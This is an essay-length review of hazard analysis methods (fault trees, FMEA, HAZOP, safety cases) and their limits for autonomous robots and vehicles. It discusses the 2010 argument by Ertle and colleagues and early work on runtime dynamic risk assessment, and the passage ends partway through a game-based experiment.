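# Autonomy and the limits of hazard analysis: assuring safety when a system and its environment cannot be fully specified in advance

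## What a hazard analysis needs before it can begin

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a machine, vehicle or industrial plant could hurt people, and for the causes of each. Engineers normally do it before the system goes into use, while they can still change the design cheaply. They use the results in most later safety decisions, such as which guards to fit, what to test, and whether to allow the system to operate at all.

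Autonomous systems, which choose their own actions in operation without a person directing each one, make this practice harder. People often want a robot or a driverless car to be autonomous because nobody can list in advance everything it will meet, but a hazard analysis starts from something close to such a list. An ordinary factory robot behind a fence doesn't pose this difficulty, so it is the easiest case in which to see how much information the analysis needs at the start.

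### The robot, the fence and the terms

The robot in this example is a large arm that lifts metal castings off a conveyor and loads them into a milling machine, following the same programmed path all day. A mesh fence with one gate surrounds it. Opening the gate trips a switch that cuts power to the arm's motors, an arrangement engineers call an interlock. The robot is invented, but the layout is conventional, and most of its features appear in OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual the US workplace safety regulator wrote for its inspectors.

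An accident is an event that injures someone or does other unacceptable damage. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm when a triggering event occurs, such as a robot's heavy arm moving fast within reach of a person. Risk combines how bad the accident would be with how likely it is. Seward, Bradley and Margrave (1994), in *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots*, place the hazard between safe operation and the accident, as a stage where the right action restores safety and the wrong one leads to harm. Engineers look for hazards and not only accidents because they can still act to prevent harm at the hazard stage.

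The analyst also has to define the boundary between the system and its environment. *Securing the Interface* (Ladkin, 2009) defines a system as a collection of agents, meaning things that exhibit behaviour, and its environment as the objects outside it that take part in that behaviour. This boundary can be hard to draw. *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013) repeats an example about a robot on a car assembly line. The designer has programmed the screws, the chassis and the path between them into the controller, so on one reading they all belong to the system and the robot has no environment, although an onlooker sees a robot surrounded by screws, tools and a chassis. The casting robot is much the same, and only people remain outside the program.

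Ertle also applies the hazard triangle, which the safety engineer Clifton Ericson published in 2005, to industrial robots. Its corners are a source of harm (usually energy), a trigger, and a person or thing exposed. A hazard exists only while all three are present. For the casting robot, the source is the arm's kinetic energy, the trigger is a worker stepping into the path of a fast movement, and the person exposed is the worker. Engineers can therefore remove the hazard by dealing with any one of the three. They can limit the arm's speed and force until a blow causes no injury, though a slow, weak arm may be useless for shifting castings. They can keep people out with a fence. If the job needs both the energy and the person, they can detect where the person is and adjust the arm's movement to avoid them, but this protection is only as reliable as the detection.

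The fence requires less knowledge than the other measures, because it protects a worker without anyone having to work out where the worker is going or why. But it protects only workers who stay outside it. OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation. A safeguard can also create a place where a worker can be crushed. In a 1984 case listed on OSHA's *Robotics* page, a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the back of the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole. OSHA's manual describes a similar accident and gives the position of the pole as a possible cause.

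### What the analyst has to have in hand

Seward and colleagues, who were working on a robot excavator at Lancaster University, list five documents that a team needs before the analysis starts. The documents cover the machine's physical characteristics, its mission (the full range of tasks it must perform), its environment, the safety criteria, and the regulations that apply. The description of the environment includes such things as temperature, noise, how close people come, and nearby objects like power cables that could turn a small mishap into a large one.

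For the casting robot, a competent team could easily write all of these. The manufacturer publishes the arm's reach and speed, the mission is one program, and the environment is a rectangle of factory floor. The surroundings still need care. OSHA wants separate risk assessments for two identical robots in the same plant, because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. Its worked example mentions a robot under a ceiling lamp that somebody will periodically have to replace, a task that drawings of the robot would not show.

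### A fault tree

In fault tree analysis, the analyst names one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards to its immediate causes, then to the causes of those, stopping at component failures and human actions that need no further breaking down. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur to produce the event above them, while any one of the causes joined by an OR gate is enough.

In this example, the top event is that, on a given working day, the arm strikes a worker who has walked in through the gate. It requires event A and either B or C. The probabilities are illustrative.

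- A: a worker opens the gate and walks in while the robot is running (0.01)
- B: the gate switch is stuck in its "closed" position (0.001)
- C: the relay that should cut the motor power has welded shut (0.0005)

This calculation assumes that the events are independent and, pessimistically, that the arm hits anyone who walks in while it is moving. The probability of B or C is 0.001 + 0.0005, minus the overlap in which both occur, or 0.0014995. Multiplying by 0.01 gives about 0.000015, or roughly one strike in 67,000 working days. At 250 working days a year, that is about one strike every 270 years. The tree also gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that suffice for the accident. Here they are A with B and A with C, so no single event is enough, which looks reassuring.

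The multiplication is valid only if the switch is no more likely to be out of action on days when someone walks in than on other days. Suppose castings jam often, and the workers, tired of restarting the robot, have taped a magnet over the switch so that it always registers a closed gate. Jams now both bring workers into the cell and lead them to disable the switch. If the magnet is in place half the times someone enters, the probability rises to about 0.005, or one strike in 200 working days, even though the tree has the same shape as before.

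Safety engineers know this weakness well. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that one manufacturing defect can make a whole set of identical valves fail together, which removes the benefit of having several. A textbook chapter from the University of Bielefeld, *What is System Safety?*, describes analyses that estimated certain failures would occur less than once in the lifetime of the universe, though those failures later occurred with some regularity.

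NASA compares a fault tree to a snapshot of one configuration of the system, at one moment, within boundaries that the analyst has fixed. This tree describes the system as a chain from gate switch to relay to motors, and it describes the surroundings with a single assumption, that people come in through the gate on one day in a hundred. NASA also states that a fault tree contains only the faults the analyst judges realistic, so it does not cover every possible cause. Someone also has to think of the top event before the analysis can start, which Seward and colleagues call the method's major failing.

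### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works forwards from a broken part to its consequences. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare trace it to a US military procedure of 1949. The analyst lists the components, the ways each can fail, the causes and the effects. In the extended version described by Seward and colleagues, the team also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for probability (P), seriousness (S) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. Two rows for the casting robot, again with made-up scores, might look like this.

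| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | P | S | D | P × S × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate switch | Stuck in "closed" position | Worn contacts | Opening the gate no longer stops the arm | 2 | 9 | 8 | 144 |
| Gripper | Lets go of a casting in mid-swing | Burst air hose | Casting flies out of the cell | 4 | 7 | 3 | 84 |

The fault tree could not contain the hazard in the second row, because the tree's top event concerned a worker inside the fence. The method assumes that the analyst already has a parts list with the intended function of every part, and knows enough about the surroundings to say where an effect ends up. The surroundings matter because a casting that flies towards a walkway is a more serious hazard than one that flies towards a blank wall.

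FMEA treats faults one at a time, as NASA points out, so it would miss an accident that needs two. It also starts from failure, and some hazards involve none. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector made the sensor work again, and it signaled the robot to resume its programmed path. The robot struck the worker even though no component had failed.

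### Two HAZOP guidewords

The hazard and operability study, HAZOP, is better at finding cases like that. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, dates it to 1963 and the Mond Division of the British chemical company ICI. A team chooses a representation of the system, lists the objects in it and their attributes, and considers what would follow if each attribute differed from what the designers intended. It works systematically through a fixed list of guidewords, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "early", and drops any pairing of guideword and attribute that makes no sense.

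Applying "more" to the speed of the casting robot gives an arm that takes longer to stop after the gate opens, so a worker who walks in briskly may reach it while it is still moving. Applying "early" to the restart after a stop gives an arm that sets off before the worker has left. This happens if a colleague sees an open gate, shuts it and presses the start button while the first worker is crouching behind the milling machine. Every component works correctly in this accident, and neither the fault tree nor the two FMEA rows include it.

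HAZOP uses words such as "early" and "more" to describe departures from an intended time or speed, so it needs a statement of what the robot is supposed to do at each step. The team must also know who might be in or near the cell when the robot does something else. Seward and colleagues say that HAZOP's success depends on accurate drawings and the team's expertise, and they consider the basic method better suited to existing technology than to new machines.

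### Complete relative to what?

In a 2005 article, Ladkin asks of every such list, "Have you thought of everything?" and, if yes, "how do you know?" The answer depends on what "everything" refers to.

If we describe the casting cell only by whether the gate is open or shut, whether the arm is moving or stopped, and whether a person is inside or outside, there are eight combinations. In two of them, a person is inside while the arm is moving. The one with the gate open is the interlock failure in the fault tree, and the one with it shut is the early restart. Listing all eight combinations confirms that there are no others. This is completeness relative to a model, and checking for it can reveal real gaps in larger problems. Ladkin (2009) reports that Bernd Sieker modelled the spoken procedure by which German non-state railways dispatch trains on lines without signals, and found situations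 for which the rules did not explicitly prescribe a next step.

But the three facts leave out the casting. The model counts "gate shut, arm moving, nobody inside" as normal production, yet in that state a burst hose can send a casting over the fence. Adding castings to the model raises the number of combinations to sixteen, but the model will still omit something. A model is complete relative to the world only if it omits nothing relevant, and counting combinations cannot establish that. In January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost much of its thrust in both engines just before landing at Heathrow. When Ladkin wrote, the strongest explanation was a previously unknown kind of icing in the fuel system. Ladkin observes that a design-time analysis considers only anticipated phenomena.

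The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, in *Identifying hazards*, says that developers of robots and autonomous systems cannot prove that they have correctly identified all hazards, and should aim to show sufficient confidence in the list "for the defined operation". Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, finds it odd that people call completeness impossible, but he too allows that a list may miss hazards. He advises stating a criterion of relative completeness, showing that the list meets it, and then trying to characterise what the criterion does not cover. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø laboratory, similarly wants analysts to know which types of hazard they have not investigated. This advice is sound, but there is no rule for when to stop looking for what the criterion leaves out. Ladkin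 mentions that Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to find omissions in a textbook example by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, and that a colleague of Ladkin's then found features Jackson had missed.

### What rests on the list

Engineers present the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Seward and colleagues call this a "safety argument" and say the developer has to make it because regulators can no longer write simple rules that define safe behaviour for intelligent machines.

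For the casting robot, the main claim would be that the cell is safe enough for loading castings in this hall with trained staff. A supporting claim for each hazard on the list would be that the design removes or controls it, with evidence such as interlock tests and measured stopping times. The argument also needs the premise that the list omits nothing important. If the list does omit something, a reviewer could still check every line of the document and find it sound, because every claim would have evidence and no test would have failed.

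### Taking the fence away

When a worker and a robot share the same space, as manufacturers increasingly want, the person is back in the hazard triangle, and engineers have to deal with the energy or the trigger instead. OSHA describes robots that slow down and stop as a sensor detects someone approaching, and others that may touch people but with limited force. For the force-limited kind, assessors must work out which part of the body the arm could hit, and whether the person could move away or would be trapped against something. Then they measure the force and pressure and compare them with the permitted limits. Without a fence, assessors need to know how people stand, lean and reach, rather than how they come through a gate.

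OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant. The fence largely kept them constant. The Lancaster excavator had a fence only around the building site, to keep out the public, and no physical barrier separated the machine from the workers. Ladkin (2009) contrasts the interlocks common on fixed robots with the "relatively sparse" safety measures then in place for mobile ones. York's guidance makes a similar distinction between closed and open environments. Brainstorming and checklists are often enough in a closed environment where a robot takes over a well-understood task, but more is needed in an open one, where nobody can list the objects, people and events in advance. In a home or a street, the description of the surroundings has no obvious end, and if the machine also chooses its own actions, the description of what it does becomes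 hard to finish too. Roboticists had put this argument together by 2010.

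## 1994 to 2010: how the conflict was noticed and argued

The Lancaster University Computerised Intelligent Excavator (LUCIE) was an early, practical example of the problem. It could dig a trench to a set depth on its own in various kinds of ground. Robots for digging, firefighting or nuclear inspection could keep people out of danger, but a machine strong enough to dig a trench is also dangerous to anyone nearby.

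### An excavator without a driver

In *Safety Critical Systems for Robot Excavation*, Zhang, Bradley and Seward (1993) describe LUCIE, a robot excavator that worked in an "unstructured environment", as having essentially the same structure as an excavator with a driver. But its control system could decide on an operation and carry it out, which gave it "an enormous potential for initiating hazardous actions". They still carried out a HAZOP study. They drew six zones around the machine, from the small volume around the arm out to the edge of the working area, and listed six classes of things it might hit: people, vehicles, structures, holes, stored materials and debris.

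The zones let them reason about an object without knowing whether it was a dumper truck or a surveyor. Zone 3 is the ring beyond the arm's reach but within the distance the moving excavator needs for an emergency stop. If anything is in that ring while the excavator is driving, stopping will not prevent a collision. In zone 4, just outside it, stopping will prevent a collision if the sensors detect the object in time.

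Their analysis had gaps, some of which they stated. The arm has to strike the ground to dig, so contact is not always a hazard, and the controller must distinguish uneven soil from an obstacle. They left safety-critical software to a parallel study, so their analysis did not cover the part of the machine that chose its actions. Their six classes also omit power cables, which Seward and colleagues named a year later.

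In that 1994 paper, Seward and colleagues also complained more generally that HAZOP, failure mode analysis and fault trees all depend on what the team already knows. They thought none of these methods was sufficient alone for an autonomous robot, and proposed a combination called CLASH, which starts from the harm. The team uses a list of injuries and other damage, such as crushing, shearing and electrocution, as HAZOP guidewords. It then traces the causes with fault trees and, after several rounds of redesign, ranks the remaining risks. This order is sensible because there are far fewer ways to injure a person than to arrange a building site. But the list was to come from a draft British standard for earth-moving machinery, so it would mostly contain harms that people already associated with such machines.

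Seward and colleagues also quoted the European Machinery Directive, which imposed safety duties for a machine used "under the conditions foreseen by the manufacturer". That wording suits a milling machine but is awkward to apply to a robot bought specifically for conditions that are hard to foresee.

### The debate in 2000

In the autumn of 2000, several safety engineers argued about computer-driven cars on a University of York mailing list. One of them, Ken Frith, asked how anyone could give assurance for something with "the ability to change itself during a continuous learning process". Harper responded that October with a paper, *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*. One of its two explanations for why existing practice coped badly was that many certification requirements, and the methods engineers had developed to meet them, rested on traditional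 assumptions.

Harper's other explanation concerned formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a program follows from its specification. These can remove errors from the description of a system, but they cannot establish that the specified behaviour is right for the system's environment, because the proof takes that behaviour as given. A machine can therefore be unsafe even if the proof is flawless.

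Harper passed on advice from several people on the list for anyone who had to put AI into a safety-critical system at that time. They recommended redesigning the system without the AI. If the customer refused, the engineer should use ordinary components to isolate or interlock the AI, based on a conventional hazard analysis. If that was also impossible, the engineer should withdraw from the project. Peter Ladkin, who also took part, interpreted the professional codes as requiring engineers to tell a customer when the state of the art could not deliver what the customer wanted.

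Medical researchers were less inclined to withdraw. John Fox, of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, published *Safe and Sound* with Subrata Das in the same year. The book presents a logic-based language for specifying software agents that help with clinical decisions, and one of its three parts discusses how intelligent and autonomous agents affect safety and hazard management. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson list explicit hazard management as one of four approaches to safety. The others include rigorous software engineering and quality control of the medical content. They accept that nobody can guarantee absolute safety.

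Fox later told Muehlhauser, in *John Fox on AI safety*, that ordinary techniques such as HAZOP are probably good enough for robots that do simple domestic chores, because such robots have so few behaviours. He thought a system with general intelligence would meet hazards that its designers often could not anticipate. On this view, hazard analysis becomes harder as the range of things a machine can do grows.

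### Four methods and a question

Philipp Ertle, Dennis Gamrad, Holger Voos and Dirk Söffker, working at two German universities, set out the general argument in 2010 in *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*. They began with the few earlier attempts they could find and judged that none overcame the basic problem.

In 2007, Åslund and colleagues extended fault tree analysis by linking the tree to components that monitor the system for faults. As Ertle and colleagues describe it, the method treats a system as safe when it has no faults, that is, when it conforms to its specification. Engineers must also specify beforehand how all the components depend on one another.

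Pace and Seward (2005) and Seward and others (2007) gave a mobile robot a probabilistic model so that it could weigh safety when deciding what to do. The model's numbers came from a fault tree. Ertle and colleagues object that people had built this tree by hand, with fixed combinations of events and fixed severities for each accident. A robot with such a model could judge that an accident already in the tree had become more likely, but it could not account for a new kind of accident until an engineer revised the tree.

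Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2008) outlined how an autonomous system might be certified, partly by considering the hazards of possible future scenarios. Ertle and colleagues reply that the effort this takes depends very strongly on how complex the environment is, and ask why anyone needs autonomous capabilities if the environment has been analysed completely.

The question poses a dilemma for the certifier. If every scenario has been worked out, an ordinary program could apparently follow the results and autonomy would be pointless, but if some scenarios are missing, the safety case relies on an incomplete list.

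### The argument of 2010

Written out in steps, the argument of Ertle and colleagues runs as follows.

1. A hazard analysis depends on a detailed examination of the system and its operating environment.
2. People need autonomy when it is difficult to foresee every situation the system will get into during normal use.
3. For complex environments, engineers must therefore build the system without first identifying the full range of its interactions with its surroundings.
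4. To obtain emergent effects, meaning useful behaviour that arises from the interaction of parts and that nobody programmed directly, engineers also leave out rigid advance plans and a fixed internal functional structure.
5. So, strictly speaking, the analyst has neither a definable environment nor a functionally predefined system to examine.

They cite Smithers for the second and third steps and Gowdy for the fourth. From the conclusion they infer that engineers cannot do enough of the safety work during development, and that the system must do some of it in operation by assessing risk itself.

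### The bowl and the stove

Their main example is a service robot asked to put a plastic bowl beside the kitchen sink. The robot recognises the bowl and looks for a flat surface to leave it on, which could be the top of the stove. If it puts the bowl there and a cooking plate is hot, the bowl may give off toxic vapour or catch fire, even though the robot has done roughly what its owner asked and nothing in it has broken.

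Ertle and colleagues apply the standard vocabulary for the causes of failure to a robot that drives too close to a fireplace and burns. If its temperature sensor was broken, the cause is a defect. If the specification required it to detect heat and the developers never implemented this, the cause is a malfunction. But if nobody thought to specify a temperature sensor, the robot burns while conforming fully to its specification. The nearest traditional label for this last case is an incomplete specification, which places the mistake in a document written before the robot existed.

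In 1994, Seward and colleagues had already noted that failure mode analysis misses accidents caused by incorrect requirements. They also defined a "secondary hazard" as one that a robot generates by acting on another object, such as by overturning a container of toxic material. Ertle therefore overstated the novelty of "object interaction hazards" when later calling them a new problem area that neither current research nor the standards addressed. The two examples still differ, because the container is dangerous in itself and the robot knocks it over, while the bowl and the stove are each harmless enough until the robot carefully puts one on the other.

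The example also counts against Fox's optimism about domestic robots. A robot that only picks things up and puts them down has about as few behaviours as a robot can have, but the danger comes from whatever objects happen to be in the kitchen, and the robot may face thousands of combinations of them.

But the bowl example is weak evidence that the environment cannot be defined. If a HAZOP team took the intention "put the bowl beside the sink" and asked what would happen if the robot put it somewhere else, they would probably think of the stove within minutes. Ertle and colleagues foresaw the accident themselves, since they described it, and any published example of an unforeseeable hazard has the same weakness. Their example shows that a robot can meet its specification and still start a fire. Whether a better team could have completed the specification depends on the steps of the argument.

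### Is autonomy only for the unforeseeable?

Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, wanted the word "autonomous" to be used more strictly. He pointed out that in biology, ethics and law it refers to something that makes its own laws. He argued that robots would have to be autonomous in this sense, and not merely self-regulating, to cope with the places where people live and work, because they would often meet situations they had never experienced. This supports the second step reasonably well, as long as "autonomous" is used in this strict sense.

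Most engineers use "autonomy" more broadly. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea of a system that can operate independently of human control, and one of its examples is the Docklands Light Railway in London. Physical barriers control people's access to the tracks, and a signalling system controls the traffic. An operator may want trains like these to save on staff, whether or not the line is predictable. Similarly, robots in space or in a nuclear plant may be useful simply because no person has to go there.

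The question put to Alexander and his co-authors has another answer. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) compares a thermostat, a driverless shuttle, a chess-playing robot, a football-playing robot and a self-driving car. The chess robot's environment is a board, its pieces and an opponent, with known rules. Yet it has no controller worked out in advance, and it chooses between strategies as the position changes. Engineers can therefore describe an environment completely and still want a machine that decides for itself, because a complete description of chess doesn't list every possible game. A hazard analysis of the chess robot wouldn't need that list either, since the risk of its arm trapping a finger is much the same whichever opening it plays.

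A defender of the 2010 argument could say that trains and chess robots are not autonomous in Smithers's sense. The second step would then hold by definition, but the argument would apply only to machines that people deliberately put into unfamiliar situations. That would exclude many systems sold as autonomous.

### From situations to environments

The weakest part of the argument is the step from situations nobody can list to an environment nobody can define. That step replaces "difficult to foresee" with "impossible" and extends a claim about individual situations to the environment as a whole.

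Smithers did not go so far. He described human environments as having "significant large scale spatial and temporal invariant structure" together with a great deal of local change and unpredictability. Walls, gravity and the temperature at which plastic softens stay the same from day to day, but the position of the bowl changes. An analyst can use the stable part, as Zhang and colleagues did when they analysed an unstructured site by zones and classes. Similarly, in Sifakis's model, designers list all the relevant types of agents and objects before use, but the number of each may change unpredictably in operation.

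Suppose a kitchen has forty movable objects and twenty places to put them. If any object can be in any place, there are 20<sup>40</sup> arrangements, or about 10<sup>52</sup>, which is too many for any team to list. If the team instead sorts the objects into five materials and the places into four kinds, one of which is "hot", it has only twenty pairs of material and place to consider, including plastic on a hot surface. For hazards that depend only on an object's material and the kind of place it is in, these twenty pairs cover every arrangement.

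A limit can cover even more situations while requiring less knowledge. "Never put anything on the stove" covers bowls, towels and objects that nobody has invented yet, much like the fence around the casting robot. But the robot must be able to recognise a stove, which can be difficult because some modern stoves look very like a worktop.

So an environment full of unforeseeable situations can be defined by classes. This gives an analyst something definite to work on, but choosing the classes is difficult, and there is no assurance that they are the right ones. A team thinking mainly about grasping would sort the objects by weight and shape, and its table would have no cell for melting. A table of pairs also leaves out hazards that need three things, such as two cleaning products that are safe in their own bottles but give off chlorine when a robot pours both into one bucket. The classes also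 have to be updated as things change, because the stove moves from "cold" to "hot" when somebody turns a knob. Sifakis remarks that traffic rules, unlike the rules of chess, are dynamic and hard to formalise.

### Does the machine lack a fixed structure?

The fourth step has the weakest support in its source. *Emergent Architectures* (Gowdy, 2000) is about reusing software. Research robots changed so fast that programs written for one were hard to move to another. Gowdy proposed adaptable interfaces between each program and the rest of the system, so that developers could let the architecture emerge from the needs of the task instead of choosing one beforehand. In the test cases, Gowdy moved critical code between a high-speed road-following vehicle and a military reconnaissance vehicle without recompiling it.

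In Gowdy's thesis, emergence happens while people are developing the robot. The two vehicles ended up with radically different architectures, but a safety analyst could have examined either one. Ertle and colleagues cite the thesis for the idea of leaving out fixed internal structures to obtain emergent effects, which sounds like a claim about robots in operation. That seems to go well beyond Gowdy's point.

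Harper would have been a better source. The Bristol laboratory where Harper worked designed large systems as collections of simple agents and expected intelligent behaviour to come from their interactions. An engineer there might know each part thoroughly and still lack a statement of what the whole does. But this was only one of several schools of design. A year before the German paper, Steck (2009) reported in *A Control Architecture for Autonomous Mobile Robotics* that designs for complex mobile robots had "largely settled" on hybrid architectures, which combine planning with fast reactions. Sifakis likewise builds an autonomous agent from five defined functions: perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation.

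The robot that Ertle and colleagues proposed also has a fixed structure, which they draw as a diagram of modules for sensing, perception, planning, execution and learning. But the learning modules can alter the robot's internal model when it does not match what the robot observes, and the planner then works from the altered model.

This suggests a better form of the fourth step. An analyst can usually get a block diagram of an autonomous robot and write a failure mode table with a row for a planner that picks the wrong surface. The effects column is much harder to fill in, because the effect depends on what the robot has learned and where it is. Frith's question about a system that changes itself was already close to this, and it applies even to machines that have a functional structure.

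### Incomplete or inadequate?

Ertle and colleagues write in their abstract that autonomous systems cannot be analysed "completely" during development, and in their introduction that a "satisfying" risk assessment at that stage also seems impossible. Even if every earlier step in the argument holds, the second claim does not follow from the first without a further step, because an incomplete analysis can still be satisfactory. The hazard list for the casting robot also omits some real-world hazards, yet factories run robots like it responsibly every day.

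Showing that an incomplete hazard analysis is also inadequate requires an estimate of how often the machine will meet something the analysis left out and how severe the consequences will be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a household robot puts down fifty objects a day and the analysis covers 99.9 percent of these placements. About 18 a year then fall outside it. If one in a thousand of those causes a fire, a household can expect a fire roughly every 55 years, but a maker with 100,000 robots in use can expect about 1,800 fires a year. The same gap in an analysis could therefore look tolerable in a laboratory and intolerable across a fleet. Ertle and colleagues offer no such figures, but they accept that if safety knowledge can never be complete, any evidence of safety has to be empirical. That is a large concession in an argument about what analysis can achieve.

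### Supplement or replace?

McDermid and colleagues don't discuss the 2010 paper, but their position can be read as a reply to it. They write that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", though engineers must supplement those processes. For example, engineers should still look for single points of failure and remove or control them. A robot's choice of where to put a bowl doesn't affect whether one broken wire can disable its brakes.

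McDermid and colleagues accept many of Ertle and colleagues' concerns. The newer autonomous systems work in surroundings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, towards objectives that people can state only partially or implicitly. A person driving from York to London fills in the details on the way. In an autonomous car, those decisions pass to a machine that lacks the understanding of the world people acquire as they grow up. McDermid and colleagues consider this transfer the most fundamental challenge. Many such systems also rely on machine learning, where engineers train a program on examples instead of defining its objectives directly.

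The transfer explains why autonomy can make gaps in a hazard analysis more dangerous even when the analysis is no less complete than before, which the 2010 argument leaves unclear. Nobody ever had a complete hazard analysis of even an ordinary excavator on an ordinary building site. The driver dealt with whatever the analysts had missed, by noticing a child at the fence or a cable in the trench, and nobody had to document how. When the driver is removed, the same omissions remain, but nobody is there to deal with them.

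McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that in complex settings analysts can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, and must then worry about whether they have enough scenarios. They think it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within the conditions its designers intended. Yet the safety argument template in their assurance method still includes the claim that developers have "completely and correctly identified" the relevant operating scenarios. They also concede that their approach isn't precise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

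Some systems therefore need much more of a supplement to the established methods than others. On the Docklands railway, those methods can support nearly all of the safety argument, because the barriers and signals keep the surroundings close to what the analysts described. For a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, they can deal with the brakes, the batteries and the force of the arm, but the supplement has to deal with most of what the robot might do with the objects it finds. McDermid and colleagues are right that the old processes still apply there, but it is less clear how much of the robot's safety those processes could establish.

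A narrower version of the 2010 conclusion holds, although the original was too strong. When designers cannot list the situations a machine will meet, and the machine chooses its own actions, an analysis done before use can be complete only for the classes and limits the analysts picked. Sooner or later the machine will act outside them, possibly with no person present to notice. Something has to handle those cases while the machine is running, and Ertle and colleagues wanted the robot to do it.

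## From 2006: systems that assess risk while they act

From 2006 onwards, several engineers tried to give vehicles and robots a limited ability to judge risk in situations that nobody had analysed beforehand, as a person does when keeping a plastic bowl off the hot stove in an unfamiliar kitchen. They called this dynamic risk assessment. While the machine operates, it estimates the risk of its current situation and of the situations it could bring about next, and it uses these estimates to choose an action.

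### Barriers or the safest action

In *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (2008), Wardziński compares two ways of keeping a driverless vehicle safe. In the first, engineers use hazard analysis to find the sequences of events that lead to accidents, then build in a barrier to interrupt each one, such as a rule that the car brakes when an object is less than ten metres ahead. In the second, the vehicle assesses the risk of each available action and carries out the safest.

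Barriers can't stop a sequence of events that the analysts missed. Wardziński also objected that barriers classify situations only as safe or unsafe, as Ertle explains in his 2013 thesis. Suppose an object lies on the road ahead and a lorry is close behind. One rule forbids driving on and another forbids hard braking. Every action is then unsafe, so the rules give the car no basis for choosing, whereas a risk estimate for each action would let it pick the least risky one. Ertle adds the case of a robot that stops in a narrow passage because it might bump into somebody. Stopping is the usual safe response, but in a burning department store the robot could block the way out.

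Earlier runtime checks had distinguished only between safe and unsafe. Ertle describes a railway system that Klein designed in 1991, in which one program proposed routes for rolling stock through a station's shunting yard and another vetoed any that broke the safety rules. Fox and Das proposed "guardian agents", programs that would watch for hazards and take charge if something seemed to be going wrong, but Fox and Das also labelled each state either safe or unsafe. Wardziński wanted a scale from complete safety to an accident.

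As Ertle reports it, Wardziński's rule is to choose the possible course of action with the lowest assessed risk. A vehicle following only this rule would stay parked, so it must also assess its progress on its mission and whether it is complying with regulations. The rule includes no method for obtaining the risk values, which Ertle criticises. *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning* (Wardziński, 2008) applied the idea to two simulated scenarios and discussed how uncertain the estimates are. It also raised the need for vehicles to cooperate, which makes sense because the risk of pulling out depends on what the other driver is about to do.

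### Predicting situations and scoring them

In *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2009), Voos and Ertle considered a robot that brings someone medicine in a yellow box. The robot might knock the person over, which they call a physical risk. Even if it moves gently, it might hand over the wrong yellow box, which they call a deliberative risk because it comes from a decision. They expressed risk in words rather than true probabilities, which they thought would take an enormous number of experiments to calculate. The goal of delivering a drug counts as a "large" risk by itself, but this drops to "small" if the vision system identifies the gripped box as the correct one with high confidence.

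A year later, Ertle and colleagues did use numbers. Their robot represents the world as a series of snapshots, called situations, and its actions as changes from one situation to another. It predicts the situation each available action would produce, then does the same from each of those situations, building a tree of possible futures.

The robot then checks every situation on the map against a store of "safety principles", which are general statements about what is dangerous, such as plastic close to strong heat. The robot also has a list of objects and their attributes, which records that a bowl is plastic and a stove is hot. The principle therefore applies to the bowl and the stove, though nobody has written a rule about either. The principle is deliberately too broad. Plastic near heat is sometimes harmless, and engineers can add exceptions when they know of them, but until then the robot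 keeps plastic away from strong heat.

When a principle applies, the robot calculates the risk as severity times probability. Both range from 0 to 1, and a severity of 1 means the worst possible accident. If a fire has a severity of 0.7 and the bowl's position makes the probability of a fire 0.1, the risk is 0.07.

A plan can avoid every dangerous situation and still pass so close to one that a single mistake would be fatal. Ertle and colleagues therefore calculate what would happen if the robot chose its next few actions at random. The number of random actions they consider is the safety margin.

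Suppose the robot is in situation S1 and has three actions, one of which leads to S2. In S2 it again has three actions, one of which leads to S3, where it is destroyed. For simplicity, assume the other actions lead to harmless situations where the robot stays. The transition matrix gives the probability that a single random action moves the robot from one situation to another.

| From | To S1 | To S2 | To S3 | To harmless situations |
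|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| S3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless situations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a safety margin of one action, the risk in S2 is 1/3, and the risk in S1 is zero because no single action from there is fatal. Multiplying the matrix M by itself gives the probabilities after two actions. The entry from S1 to S3 becomes 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is the risk in S1 with a margin of two. For a margin of n actions, the robot raises M to the power n and multiplies the result by the risk values of the situations. In this example, the risk equals the probability of destruction because destruction has a risk value of 1.

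These percentages measure how easily a wrong action in a given position could lead to harm. They aren't forecasts, because a robot that follows a plan doesn't act at random. They also depend on how the engineers count actions. Adding a fourth action in S2, such as ringing a bell, would lower the calculated risk there from 33 to 25 percent, although S2 would be just as dangerous. The method is therefore better at comparing positions within one robot's map than at showing that any of them is safe enough.

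### An arcade game with pools of acid

Ertle and colleagues tried the method in *Rocks'n'Diamonds*, a grid-based computer game. A software agent had to reach an exit door without touching any of three fields of acid or a monster that moved from side to side. The agent could also collect an emerald. The store held a single safety principle, which assigned a risk of 1 whenever the agent was in the same place as acid or the monster.

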